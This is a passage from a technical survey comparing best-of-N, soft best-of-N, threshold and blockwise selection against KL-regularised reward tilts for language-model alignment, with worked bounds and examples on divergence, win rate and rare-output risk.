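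Gui and colleagues see a practical advantage in best-of-N over methods that penalise KL explicitly. Those methods have to estimate KL from samples, which is difficult for distributions over text, and the optimisation can exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-N controls the divergence through N and needs no estimate. The optimality result applies to the win rate measured by the same score used for selection, so a faulty reward needs separate treatment.

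### Average reward is a different target

When the size of a reward matters as well as its rank, best-of-N falls further short of the KL-regularised optimum. Suppose the base model's rewards for a prompt follow a standard normal distribution. Tilting this distribution by e^(r/β) shifts its mean to 1/β, leaves its spread unchanged, and gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) nats from the base. The highest average reward available for a given divergence is therefore √(2·KL).

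| N | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward, best-of-N | Average reward, raw-reward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

As N rises from 2 to 1,000, best-of-N goes from 91% to only 94% of the gain that a tilt achieves at the same divergence. At the divergence of best-of-16, a tilt achieves a gain of 1.92, and best-of-N would need about 23 candidates to match it.

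The order reverses for win rate. At 1.84 nats, the raw-reward tilt beats the base model 91.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. The tilt gets its higher average from rare, very high scores. It makes a response three standard deviations above the mean about 50 times as likely, while best-of-16 can't raise any response's probability more than 16-fold. But about 2.8% of the tilt's responses score below the base model's median, compared with 0.0015% for best-of-16. Which rule is better depends on whether an outstanding answer makes up for several ordinary ones, which can't be determined from pairwise preferences alone.

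If the reward is pass or fail, the conflict disappears. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking then only increases the share of passing responses, and every tilt does the same. If half of the base model's programs pass, for example, best-of-N gives exactly the tilt with e^(1/β) = 2^N − 1. Best-of-N achieves both the highest average reward and the highest win rate possible at its actual KL divergence.

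Using the same N for every prompt can add to the shortfall on average reward. In the continuous case, best-of-N has the same divergence on every prompt, but a raw-reward tilt with a single β has a larger divergence where rewards vary more. Suppose rewards are normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 1.5 on the other half. For the same average divergence, the single-β tilt then gains about 12% more than tilts that have equal KL on every prompt. This comparison assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on every prompt. For win rate, equal KL on every prompt is optimal because u has the same distribution on all of them.

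In experiments, however, best-of-N often does better than reinforcement learning aimed at the raw reward. Amini and colleagues steered a small model, GPT-2, towards positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's output as the reward. Best-of-N gave the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained to imitate best-of-N accounted for half of the points on the frontier, both for average reward and for win rate. These results are consistent with the theory because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the raw-reward tilt is by definition at least as good as any other method, so a trained model that does worse than best-of-N has failed to reach its own optimum.

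Softer selection rules can get closer to the raw-reward tilt without any training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) and *ExpBoN* (2026) describe two such rules, whose average reward converges to the tilt's as the number of candidates grows.

### The square-root bound and its tail condition

The normal example is an instance of a general limit. Researchers had observed that the gain in reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Mroueh showed that no method can make the reward grow faster than this when the base model's rewards have thin enough tails.

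The proof uses the objective from the start of this section. No distribution can score higher than β·log Z, so for every q and every positive β,

E_q[r] − m ≤ β · KL(q ‖ p) + β · log E_p[ e^((r − m)/β) ],

where m is the base model's average reward. The last term depends only on how the base model's rewards spread around their mean. The condition that they are *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ means that this logarithm is at most σ²/(2β²), its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most β·KL + σ²/(2β). It is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), which gives

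E_q[r] − m ≤ σ · √( 2 · KL(q ‖ p) ).

With normal rewards, a distribution at KL divergence D from the base can raise the mean reward by at most √(2D) standard deviations. The exponentially tilted distribution reaches this ceiling exactly, and best-of-N stays just below it. For best-of-N, D is at most log N − (N−1)/N, so that bound can be used in place of D. At N = 16 the ceiling is then 1.92 standard deviations. Because the ceiling grows with the square root of the divergence, doubling it takes four times the divergence, or about 4,200 draws.

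Since the bound covers every q, a better algorithm can't beat it. Mroueh notes that a different base model might, if its rewards had heavier tails. For *sub-gamma* rewards, whose upper tail can fall off as slowly as an exponential distribution's, the ceiling becomes

σ · √(2 · KL) + b · KL,

where b measures how heavy the tail is. With exponentially distributed rewards (σ = b = 1), this is 3.75 at the divergence of best-of-16. The raw-reward tilt gains 3.29, but best-of-16 gains only 2.38, or 72% of that. Its shortfall was 8% with normal rewards, so the ranking-based rule loses more when a few responses score far above the rest.

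The tail condition therefore needs checking against actual scores. Bounded rewards always satisfy it, but a typical reward model ends in a linear layer whose output is unbounded, as Mroueh points out. If the tail is heavy enough, Z is infinite for every β, and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum because some distribution will always score higher. Best-of-N remains well defined because it uses only ranks. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies what bounds are still possible in this case.

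### What asymptotic equivalence means

Yang and colleagues are often cited for showing that best-of-N and KL-regularised reinforcement learning are equivalent in the limit. They compare best-of-N with the raw-reward tilt, and their assumptions explain most of the apparent conflict between their result and the gaps above.

Their model is *memoryless*, meaning that each response is a sequence of m tokens drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The reward is a sum of scores, one per token. The number of candidates grows exponentially with length, N = e^(mδ), where δ is a fixed KL budget per token. They prove that

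KL(best-of-N ‖ raw-reward tilt) / m → 0 as m → ∞.

The argument uses token frequencies, which in this model determine both the probability and the reward of a response. When m is large, a batch of e^(mδ) responses of m tokens each almost certainly includes some with any given set of frequencies whose KL divergence from the base model is less than δ nats per token, and none whose divergence is clearly greater. Picking the response with the highest reward therefore amounts to maximising reward under a limit on KL divergence, and the tilt is the solution to that problem. In one example with three possible tokens, responses of ten tokens and about three candidates, the average token frequencies were already very close to the tilt's.

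A second result of theirs is that if a distribution stays within the KL budget and its average reward is ε below the optimum, its divergence from the tilt is at most ε/β. For best-of-16 with normal rewards, the shortfall is 0.15 and 1/β is 1.92, so the bound is 0.29 nats. At N = 1,000 it is 0.67 nats. For normal rewards the distance keeps growing without limit, at about half the logarithm of log N. This is compatible with the theorem, in which log N is proportional to length, because the distance grows far more slowly than log N. Yang and colleagues sometimes describe the divergence itself as vanishing, but they prove only that the divergence per token vanishes.

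The limit is also far from ordinary use. With δ = 0.11, the value in their example, a 500-token response would require e^55 candidates, more than 10^23. In practice N stays fixed as responses get longer, so the budget per token shrinks towards zero. In real language models, each token also depends on the earlier ones, and few rewards are sums over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the question for Markov chains, a simple kind of model with memory, and rewards that break down into local parts.

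Yang and colleagues also report numerical tests on cases their assumptions don't cover. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The way they generated the rewards may partly explain the first result. Their reward is the logarithm of a second random distribution. If they produced that distribution by scaling uniform random numbers to sum to 1, its logarithm is almost exactly the log quantile plus a constant, and for a log-quantile reward, best-of-N and the tilt are the same distribution.

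Mroueh gives a bound for finite N when rewards lie between −M and M, but the bound contains the factor e^(2M/β), which grows quickly as selection gets sharper. For uniform rewards at N = 2, the bound is several hundred nats, while the actual divergence is 0.28 nats. For a particular reward, it is more reliable to compare best-of-N with the tilt directly, as in the normal and exponential examples.

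### Closing the win-rate gap with a random N

A small change to the procedure removes even the small gap in win rate. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which draws the number of candidates at random for each prompt. The program draws a count from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one candidate, and then runs best-of-N as usual. Averaging the factor N·u^(N−1) over the possible values of N gives the likelihood ratio

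(1 + μu) · e^(μ(u−1)).

Apart from the factor 1 + μu, this is an exponential tilt by the quantile. Khalaf and colleagues compared Best-of-Poisson with the optimal tilt at equal average reward, assuming uniformly distributed rewards, so that the reward is the quantile and its average is the win rate. They found numerically that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence was at most 0.007 nats above the optimum's. In the same comparison, ordinary best-of-2 is about 0.02 nats above the optimum.

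The remaining difference comes from adding 1 to the count. Suppose instead that the program draws N from a Poisson distribution with mean c and, if the count is zero, draws the count again. The number of candidates with a quantile above t then has a Poisson distribution with mean c(1 − t) before any redraw, so the chance that there are none is e^(−c(1−t)). The winner's quantile is below t if there are no candidates above t but at least one candidate overall. Taking the redraws into account, this has probability

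( e^(−c(1−t)) − e^(−c) ) / ( 1 − e^(−c) ).

Differentiating with respect to t gives the density of the winner's quantile:

c · e^(ct) / ( e^c − 1 ).

If rewards are treated as continuous, best-of-N with a Poisson number of candidates, conditioned on at least one, samples exactly from Gui and colleagues' win-rate-optimal tilt. It therefore attains the highest possible win rate at its KL divergence from the base model.

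The average number of candidates is c/(1 − e^(−c)). Matching the divergence of best-of-2 takes 2.55 draws on average, and matching best-of-16 takes 17.03. At N = 16, about one extra draw raises the win rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is hardly worthwhile. Finer control over the divergence may be more useful. Best-of-N jumps from zero nats at N = 1 to 0.19 at N = 2, while c can take any positive value and so reach any divergence in between. The drawback is that the amount of computation varies from one prompt to the next.

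Randomising N can't produce every tilt. Whatever the distribution of N, the likelihood ratio is a sum of powers of u with no negative coefficients. The tilt that maximises average reward for normally distributed scores doesn't have this form, because its likelihood ratio is zero at u = 0 and has infinite slope there. Producing that tilt requires a rule that uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

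## Ways to make selection more or less greedy

In best-of-N, the number of candidates is the only control over how strongly selection favours high scores. Other rules pick among the candidates at random with a bias towards high scores (soft selection), stop at the first response above a threshold, or make several selections within one response. Gui and colleagues point out that most steering methods multiply the base model's probability of each response by a factor that never falls as the reward rises. For best-of-N with continuous rewards, that factor is N·u^(N−1), where u is the response's reward quantile. The factor is a gentler curve for soft selection and a step for a threshold. Selection within a response doesn't fit this form, because a response's new probability also depends on how its unfinished parts scored.

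### The number of candidates

N sets both the sharpness of selection and the amount of computation, since every extra candidate requires another generation and another call to the scorer. Raising the sharpness therefore always takes more computation, and lowering it leaves some of the candidates already drawn unused. For example, a program that has generated 64 responses but wants only the sharpness of best-of-4 can pick four at random and return the best of those. This gives exactly the best-of-4 distribution, but the other 60 responses contribute nothing.

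N must also be a whole number, so control is coarse when N is small. Beirami and colleagues note that the formula for the best-of-N distribution extends to fractional N. Methods that train a model to imitate best-of-N use this extension, though it isn't obvious how to sample directly from the fractional-N distribution. Drawing N at random, as in Best-of-Poisson, allows intermediate levels of sharpness, but sharper selection still requires more samples on average.

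### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N adds a control that costs no extra samples. The procedure in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has three steps:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt, independently, from the base model.
2. Compute the reward r_i of each response.
3. Return response i with probability e^(λ·r_i) / (e^(λ·r_1) + … + e^(λ·r_N)).

The number λ is the *inverse temperature*. (That paper uses λ for the temperature itself, which is the reciprocal, while Khalaf and colleagues use it as here.) For four candidates with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, the selection probabilities are as follows:

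| Reward of candidate | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 3.2% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 23.7% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Average reward returned | 1.50 | 2.49 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

A one-point lead multiplies a candidate's odds by e^λ, which is 2.7 at λ = 1 and 20 at λ = 3. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the odds, but multiplying the rewards does. If the same four candidates had scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the top one would win 86% of the time at λ = 1 instead of 64%. Ordinary best-of-N would return the same candidate with either set of scores.

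A value of λ is therefore meaningful only for a particular reward model, and developers who replace that model have to set λ again. As with the raw-reward tilt, a single λ also selects more sharply on prompts where the scores are more spread out. Replacing each reward with its estimated quantile removes this dependence but also discards how far apart the scores are.

The rule is equivalent to ordinary best-of-N with a noisy scorer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) links soft selection to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of sampling from such probabilities. If the program adds independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, divided by λ, to each reward and picks the maximum, it selects each candidate with exactly the probability in step 3. The added noise has a standard deviation of 1.28/λ, which is slightly larger than the one-point gaps in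 the table at λ = 1 and less than half their size at λ = 3.

### The distribution that soft selection creates

A response y can occupy any of the N positions in the batch, and each position holds it with probability p(y | x). Whether the program then selects it depends on the other N − 1 candidates. The resulting distribution is

q(y | x) = N · p(y | x) · E[ e^(λr(y)) / ( e^(λr(y)) + S ) ],

where S is the sum of e^(λr) over N − 1 fresh draws from the base model.

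At λ = 0, every candidate has the same weight, so the expectation is 1/N and q is the base model. As λ goes to infinity, the fraction becomes 1 if y outscores all the other draws and 0 if any draw outscores it. Its average is u^(N−1) for continuous rewards, which gives ordinary best-of-N. (A negative λ favours low scores and leads to worst-of-N.)

If λ stays fixed while N grows, S settles close to (N − 1)Z, where Z = E_p[e^(λr)] is the mean of each term. The likelihood ratio then approaches e^(λr(y))/Z, so soft selection converges to the exponential tilt of the raw reward with 1/β = λ. Ordinary best-of-N has no such limit, because it keeps moving towards only the highest-scoring responses as N grows.

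Soft best-of-N converges to the tilt because it is a form of *importance resampling*, a general method for sampling from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. The method draws candidates from an easier distribution, weights each by its target probability divided by its probability under the easier distribution, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Here the base model supplies the candidates and the tilt is the target, so the weight is e^(λr)/Z. The unknown Z is the same for every candidate and cancels when the weights are divided by their sum, so soft best-of-N works without computing it.

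Using the sizes of the scores, rather than only their order, can matter a great deal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* includes an example with three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239, at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats from the base distribution. A tilt with the same divergence reaches 0.318, so best-of-4 achieves only two-thirds of the gain available at that divergence. Best-of-4 raises the middle output's probability from 20% to 50% because that output ranks above the most common one, even though its reward is low. The tilt leaves the middle output at about 19% and raises the best one to 34%. Soft selection needs at least nine candidates to match that 34%, because only 34% of batches of eight contain the best output and soft selection doesn't always pick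 it.

### How fast soft selection approaches the tilt

The main theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* limits the remaining distance for a given N. Let V be the variance of the weight e^(λr) under the base model, divided by the square of its mean. Then

KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N).

The proof starts from the exact distribution above. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so replacing S with its mean, (N − 1)Z, gives a lower bound on q(y | x). The ratio of the tilt's probability of y to the soft rule's is therefore at most (1/N)·e^(λr(y))/Z + (N − 1)/N. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over responses from the tilt, which is at most the logarithm of the average ratio. Under the tilt, e^(λr)/Z averages 1 + V, which gives the bound.

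The two-outcome model from earlier sections, where the right and wrong answers start out equally likely, shows how loose this is. At λ = log 3, or about 1.1, the tilt gives the right answer three times the weight of the wrong one, so it returns the right answer 75% of the time.

| N | Right answers under soft best-of-N | KL(tilt ‖ soft), nats | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.0354 | 0.118 |
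| 4 | 69.4% | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 73.8% | 0.0004 | 0.016 |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates reduces the bound by a factor of about four but the actual divergence by a factor of about 19. The paper claims that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general, and supports this partly with a formula for the two-outcome model. At N = 4 that formula gives 0.0625 nats, but direct calculation gives 0.0077. The 1/N rate is a reliable upper limit on the distance from the tilt, but it can greatly overstate that distance.

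Ordinary best-of-2 also returns the right answer 75% of the time in this model. When the reward is pass or fail, best-of-N is itself a tilt of the base distribution, so soft selection needs many candidates to approach a distribution that hard selection produces with two. The advantage of soft selection in such tasks is finer control between whole values of N.

Sharper tilts need many more candidates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most ε from the tilt whenever λ ≤ log(1 + 4Nε). For ε = 0.1, this allows λ up to 2.0 with 16 candidates, 3.3 with 64 and 6.0 with 1,000. At larger λ, the highest-scoring responses have a large share of the tilt's probability but may not appear in the batch. The rule then usually returns the highest-scoring candidate in the batch, as ordinary best-of-N does.

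For normally distributed rewards, a tilt with the same divergence as best-of-16 has V ≈ 38. The theorem's bound on the remaining distance is 0.47 nats at N = 64 and 0.04 nats at N = 1,000. Ordinary best-of-23 would match the tilt's average reward but diverge more from the base model. Approximating the tilt closely is therefore worthwhile mainly when limiting divergence matters more than saving computation.

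The problem is worse for longer responses. If a response consists of independent parts whose rewards add up, 1 + V for the whole response is the product of 1 + V for each part. For a response with 100 independent copies of the two-outcome choice above, this product is 1.25^100, or about 5 billion, and the bound is small only when N is even larger.

The same resampling step can also change how strongly the base model's probabilities count. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) targets a distribution proportional to p(y | x)^α · e^(λr). Since the candidates come from p, each one's weight is p^(α−1) · e^(λr), which is soft best-of-N with (α − 1) · log p added to the scaled reward. The 1/N bound still applies because only the reward has changed. Setting α above 1 favours responses that the base model already makes likely, while α = 0 cancels the base model's preferences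 among the candidates. Small changes in α can have large effects on long responses. If two candidates' log-probabilities differ by 30 nats, raising α from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the odds between them by about 20.

### How far soft selection can move the base model

Aminian and colleagues bound the divergence from the base model for rewards between 0 and R:

KL(soft best-of-N ‖ base) ≤ log[ N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λR)) ].

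The bound follows from the exact distribution. A response's likelihood increases most when it has the maximum reward R and the other N − 1 samples have reward 0. Its weight is then e^(λR), the other weights sum to N − 1, and its likelihood ratio is N·e^(λR)/(e^(λR) + N − 1), which is the quantity inside the logarithm above. No likelihood ratio can exceed this, so KL, which is an average of log-ratios, can't exceed its logarithm. The same quantity limits how much more likely any single response can become, which matters for rare and harmful responses.

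At λ = 0 the bound is zero. For very large N it approaches λR, so a modest λ keeps the model close to its base however many candidates the program draws. As λ goes to infinity the bound approaches log N, which is looser than the familiar log N − (N − 1)/N for ordinary best-of-N. Soft best-of-N also satisfies the familiar bound for every λ, because it is equivalent to ordinary best-of-N with a noisy scorer. Adding continuous noise to the scores removes all ties, so the divergence for pairs of a response and its noise is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, and discarding the noise can't increase it.

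In the two-outcome example with N = 4 and λ = log 3, the bound from Aminian and colleagues is 0.69 nats and the familiar bound is 0.64, while the true divergence is 0.08. Both bounds are far too high because the right answer is common, so the sample usually contains other copies of it that could be selected instead. The limit on the likelihood ratio is nearly exact when the top response is very rare and almost everything else scores zero.

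### Sampling until a response clears a threshold

Instead of fixing the number of candidates, a program can fix the quality it will accept. It draws one response at a time and returns the first whose reward reaches a threshold Φ. Beirami and colleagues analyse this rule under the name *rewind-and-repeat*. Let w be the share of the base model's responses that clear the threshold. Since every attempt is a fresh draw, the accepted response follows the base model's distribution restricted to responses that pass:

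q(y | x) = p(y | x)/w if r(x, y) ≥ Φ, and 0 otherwise.

Every accepted response has the same likelihood ratio, 1/w, so the average log-ratio is simply

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/w).

For the win rate, compare an accepted response with a fresh one from the base model. The fresh response fails the threshold with probability 1 − w and then always loses. Otherwise, both are random draws from the same passing group, and each is as likely as the other to come out ahead. The total is

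win rate = (1 − w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2.

Both formulas are exact even when rewards tie or responses repeat. The number of attempts averages 1/w and also gives an estimate of the divergence. If the k-th response is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), or zero when k = 1. Beirami and colleagues prove that this estimate averages exactly log(1/w), so estimating the divergence doesn't require the model's probabilities or the value of w.

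*Top-fraction selection* picks at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the base model's responses. For a single prompt, this gives the same distribution as a fixed threshold with w = 1/M, but the two methods differ across multiple prompts. A fixed threshold might accept 90% of responses to an easy prompt, which takes 1.1 draws on average and gives a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the base model. On a hard prompt it might accept only one in 1,000, which takes 1,000 draws on average and gives 6.9 nats. Top-fraction selection uses the same w for every prompt, but the program has to estimate the cut-off for each one. A fixed threshold works better with pass/fail code tests than with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because the reward model's scores have no natural zero.

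A simple approximation to top-fraction selection is to draw N candidates and return one of the best k at random. A response's likelihood ratio to the base model is then N/k times the probability that fewer than k of the other N − 1 candidates outscore it. This ratio can't exceed N/k, so choosing among the top 4 of 64 makes no response more than 16 times as likely as under the base model. As N grows with k/N fixed, the ratio approaches that of exact top-fraction selection, which is N/k for responses above the score threshold and zero for those below it.

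### The rules at equal divergence and equal cost

Setting w = e^(−KL) gives the threshold rule the same divergence as best-of-N with continuous rewards:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N win rate | Threshold win rate | Average draws for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 58.8% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 73.5% | 1.9 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 92.0% | 6.3 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 23.9 |

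Best-of-N has the higher win rate in every row. The threshold increases the probability of a barely acceptable response as much as that of an excellent one, and it removes responses just below the cut-off. Best-of-N changes probabilities gradually, in proportions close to optimal for win rate.

The same ordering appears in the small discrete example with base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-3 has a win rate of 68.3% at 0.32 nats, while a threshold that excludes only the worst output has a win rate of 65.0% at 0.36 nats. With only three outputs, the threshold rule has just one other useful setting, which keeps only the best output, at 2.3 nats.

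Average reward separates the rules differently. With normally distributed rewards and a divergence of 1.84 nats, the three main options compare as follows:

| Rule | Win rate | Average reward (standard deviations above the base mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 94.1% | 1.77 |
| Soft best-of-N, very large N (λ = 1.92) | 91.2% | 1.92 |
| Threshold at the top 16% | 92.0% | 1.52 |

The first two rows repeat the earlier comparison between best-of-N and the raw-reward tilt. The threshold has a slightly higher win rate than soft selection but the lowest average reward of the three. The choice of objective also affects theoretical rankings. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that earlier approaches to inference-time alignment are suboptimal when win rate is the objective.

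Thresholds and best-of-N can also be fairly compared at equal computation, where Beirami and colleagues concede that thresholds raise the reward more. With a threshold at the top sixteenth, the program makes 16 draws on average, as many as best-of-16. Its win rate is 96.9% instead of 94.1%, and with normal rewards its average is 1.97 standard deviations instead of 1.77. The threshold rule stops as soon as a draw passes, which leaves more draws for prompts where the first ones are poor. But its divergence is also higher, at 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. A threshold that only matches the win rate of best-of-16 needs 8.5 draws on average and has a divergence of 2.14 nats.

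For tasks where only a correct answer matters, that is a good trade-off. In a deployed system, however, the average can be misleading, because when the mean is 16 draws, about 4.5% of requests need more than 48. A threshold rule also loses part of its saving if it generates candidates all at once, as best-of-N can, and it needs a limit on attempts and a fallback when nothing passes. Beirami and colleagues suggest that combining the two rules might better balance computation, reward and divergence, but they leave the design open.

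### Selecting block by block

Selection can also happen while a response is still being written. In blockwise best-of-N, the program draws N continuations of B tokens each, scores the text so far with each continuation attached, keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats until the response ends. Beirami and colleagues attribute the method to Mudgal and colleagues' work on controlled decoding. If B is longer than any response, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-N.

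The divergence adds up over the blocks. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it, so its log-ratio is the sum of the blocks' log-ratios. Choosing one block is ordinary best-of-N with the text so far as the prompt, and its expected contribution is therefore at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Adding the contributions gives

KL(blockwise ‖ base) ≤ (average number of blocks) · [ log N − (N − 1)/N ],

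where the average is over the responses that blockwise selection produces, and an incomplete final block counts as one.

With eight blocks and N = 4, the limit is 8 × 0.636 = 5.1 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4 on whole responses. Both methods generate about the same number of tokens, since four continuations of each of eight blocks add up to four full responses. Whole-response selection would need about 440 candidates to have the same limit. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio for a complete response rises even faster, from 4 to 4^8, or 65,536, because each selection can make a block up to four times as likely.

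These figures are upper limits. Short blocks are often predictable, and if all four continuations finish a phrase the same way, there is nothing to choose between. Such repeats already make the KL formula inaccurate for short answers, and in blockwise selection they can occur at every step.

Selecting each part of a response separately, rather than selecting among whole responses, is useful when good responses consist of many good parts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies a simplified model in which the parts are independent and the reward is the average of their rewards. If a response consists of 100 such choices, each right with probability ½, selecting the better of two draws at every choice raises the expected share of right choices from 50% to 75%. Only about one in 3.5 million whole responses from the base model has at least 75 right choices, because right and wrong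 choices tend to balance out. In general, the number of whole responses needed for a given gain in the average grows exponentially with the number of parts.

Selecting in parts takes fewer samples, but it doesn't reduce the divergence needed for the gain. Each choice contributes 0.131 nats, for a total of 13.1, and no method could reach 75% with less divergence, since the result is exactly the optimal tilt. The model is idealised, according to the paper, in the same ways as the memoryless model of the previous section. Beirami and colleagues say that in practice blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an N ten times smaller.

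### Scoring unfinished text

Blockwise selection has to score unfinished text, but most reward models are trained on complete responses. The opening of a proof may read well even if the approach fails. According to Beirami and colleagues, Mudgal and colleagues argue that the score should be a *value function*, the expected final reward if generation continues from that point. Developers can train a second model to predict this value, but its errors then affect every block. The bound on divergence holds for any partial score, even a useless one, so it doesn't guarantee that moving away from the base distribution improves the response.

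Even a perfect value function depends on how the rest of the response will be generated. Suppose one opening always leads to a final reward of 0.6, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the base model finishes the response alone, the safe opening is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 against 0.5. But if the program will select the best of four continuations in the next block, and can tell success from failure, the risky opening has an expected reward of 0.94. A value function that assumes the base model will continue without selection would wrongly favor the safe opening.

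The number of scoring calls also rises, from four to 32 in the eight-block example. Selecting at every token would require many more calls, which can be impractical with a large reward model. For mathematics and other step-by-step problems, a reasoning step is a more natural block, and process reward models already score individual steps.

Soft selection can also be applied within a response. Reward Augmented Decoding, which Wang and colleagues describe as a related method, uses the reward model to adjust how each token is sampled. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares stepwise soft selection with a particle method from Puri and colleagues. After each reasoning step, the soft rule picks one partial solution and draws N continuations from it. The particle method keeps N partial solutions, samples N times from them with replacement in proportion to the same exponential weights,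 and continues each sampled copy. Several lines of reasoning can therefore survive a step where the partial scores are misleading.

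## What staying close to the base model protects

A reward covers only part of what people want from a model. A reward model for helpfulness doesn't measure whether the model can still do arithmetic or keep its answers short. The usual argument for a low KL divergence is that it protects such abilities and habits without anyone having to list them. Beirami and colleagues state that a small divergence is desirable because it implies the new policy largely keeps the base model's capabilities. *InfAlign* (2024), which adapts training to models that will later be used with procedures such as best-of-N, similarly describes the KL penalty as preserving a fine-tuned model's core capabilities while it acquires a new one.

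This argument assumes that a small divergence means the model's behaviour changes little on the prompts measured, and that this carries over to other prompts. Best-of-N trivially satisfies the second assumption because it leaves the weights unchanged, so switching selection off restores the base model exactly. The first assumption is harder to defend, and the argument needs both for models trained to imitate best-of-N.

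### Three meanings of closeness

"Close to the base model" can mean that the average log-ratio is small, that no output becomes much more likely, or that traits the reward doesn't measure stay the same. A policy can be close in one of these ways and far in another.

The average log-ratio is the KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2). This bound is useful at 0.02 nats, where it is 10 percentage points. It rises to 31 points at the divergence of best-of-2, and above 2 nats it exceeds 100 points and guarantees nothing. Removing a behaviour takes especially little divergence. If 10% of the base model's answers include a warning about uncertainty, a policy that samples only from the other 90% never gives the warning, and its divergence is log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, which is less than that of best-of-2.

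A limit on the likelihood ratio offers a different kind of protection. As shown earlier, best-of-N can make no output more than N times as likely as the base model does, whatever the reward. But this limit restricts only increases, so it wouldn't prevent the warning from disappearing either.

Whether other traits stay the same depends on how the selection rule reweights responses. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. If a trait is equally common at every reward level for a prompt, its frequency doesn't change, even at N = 1,000. The same is true of soft best-of-N, thresholds and the exponential tilt. An arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence from the base model could change that trait completely.

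Best-of-N shifts traits that are correlated with the reward. Suppose reward and response length are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Best-of-8 raises the average reward by 1.42 standard deviations, so it raises the average length by 1.42ρ standard deviations. The increase in length is 0.43 standard deviations when ρ = 0.3 and zero when ρ = 0, although the KL divergence is 1.20 nats in both cases.

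### Equal KL, different risks

The difference between an average and a ceiling matters most for rare, harmful outputs. One example is an output with a base probability of 1 in 100,000, under best-of-100 and under an arbitrary policy at the same divergence, log 100 − 99/100 = 3.62 nats.

Under best-of-100, the limit on the likelihood ratio keeps the output's probability to at most 100 × 0.00001, or 1 in 1,000.

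For the arbitrary policy, let a be the new probability of the harmful output, and group all other responses together. Grouping can't increase the KL divergence, so a must satisfy

a · log(a / 0.00001) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a) / 0.99999) ≤ 3.62.

At a = 0.37, the left-hand side is 0.37 × 10.52 − 0.63 × 0.46 = 3.60, which is just within the limit. A policy can reach this value by returning the harmful output 37% of the time and otherwise sampling from the base model's other responses. This makes the harmful output 37,000 times as likely, but the logarithm reduces that factor to 10.5, and the average weights it by only 0.37.

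| Base probability of the output | Highest probability under best-of-100 | Highest probability under any policy at 3.62 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 20% |

If an output is rare under the base model, best-of-N strongly limits how often it can appear, but a KL limit alone barely limits it. Even at a much tighter limit of 0.1 nats, a policy could produce the 1-in-100,000 output 1.6% of the time. Averaging over prompts can hide larger departures from the base model, because an average of 0.1 nats could consist of 10 nats on one prompt in 100 and none on the rest.

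The 37% policy is a worst case, but KL-regularised optimisation can produce it. If all other responses had equal rewards, the exponential tilt would reach 37% once the harmful output's reward exceeded theirs by about 11β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A reward model with an unbounded output could give such a score by mistake.

### Response length under selection and training

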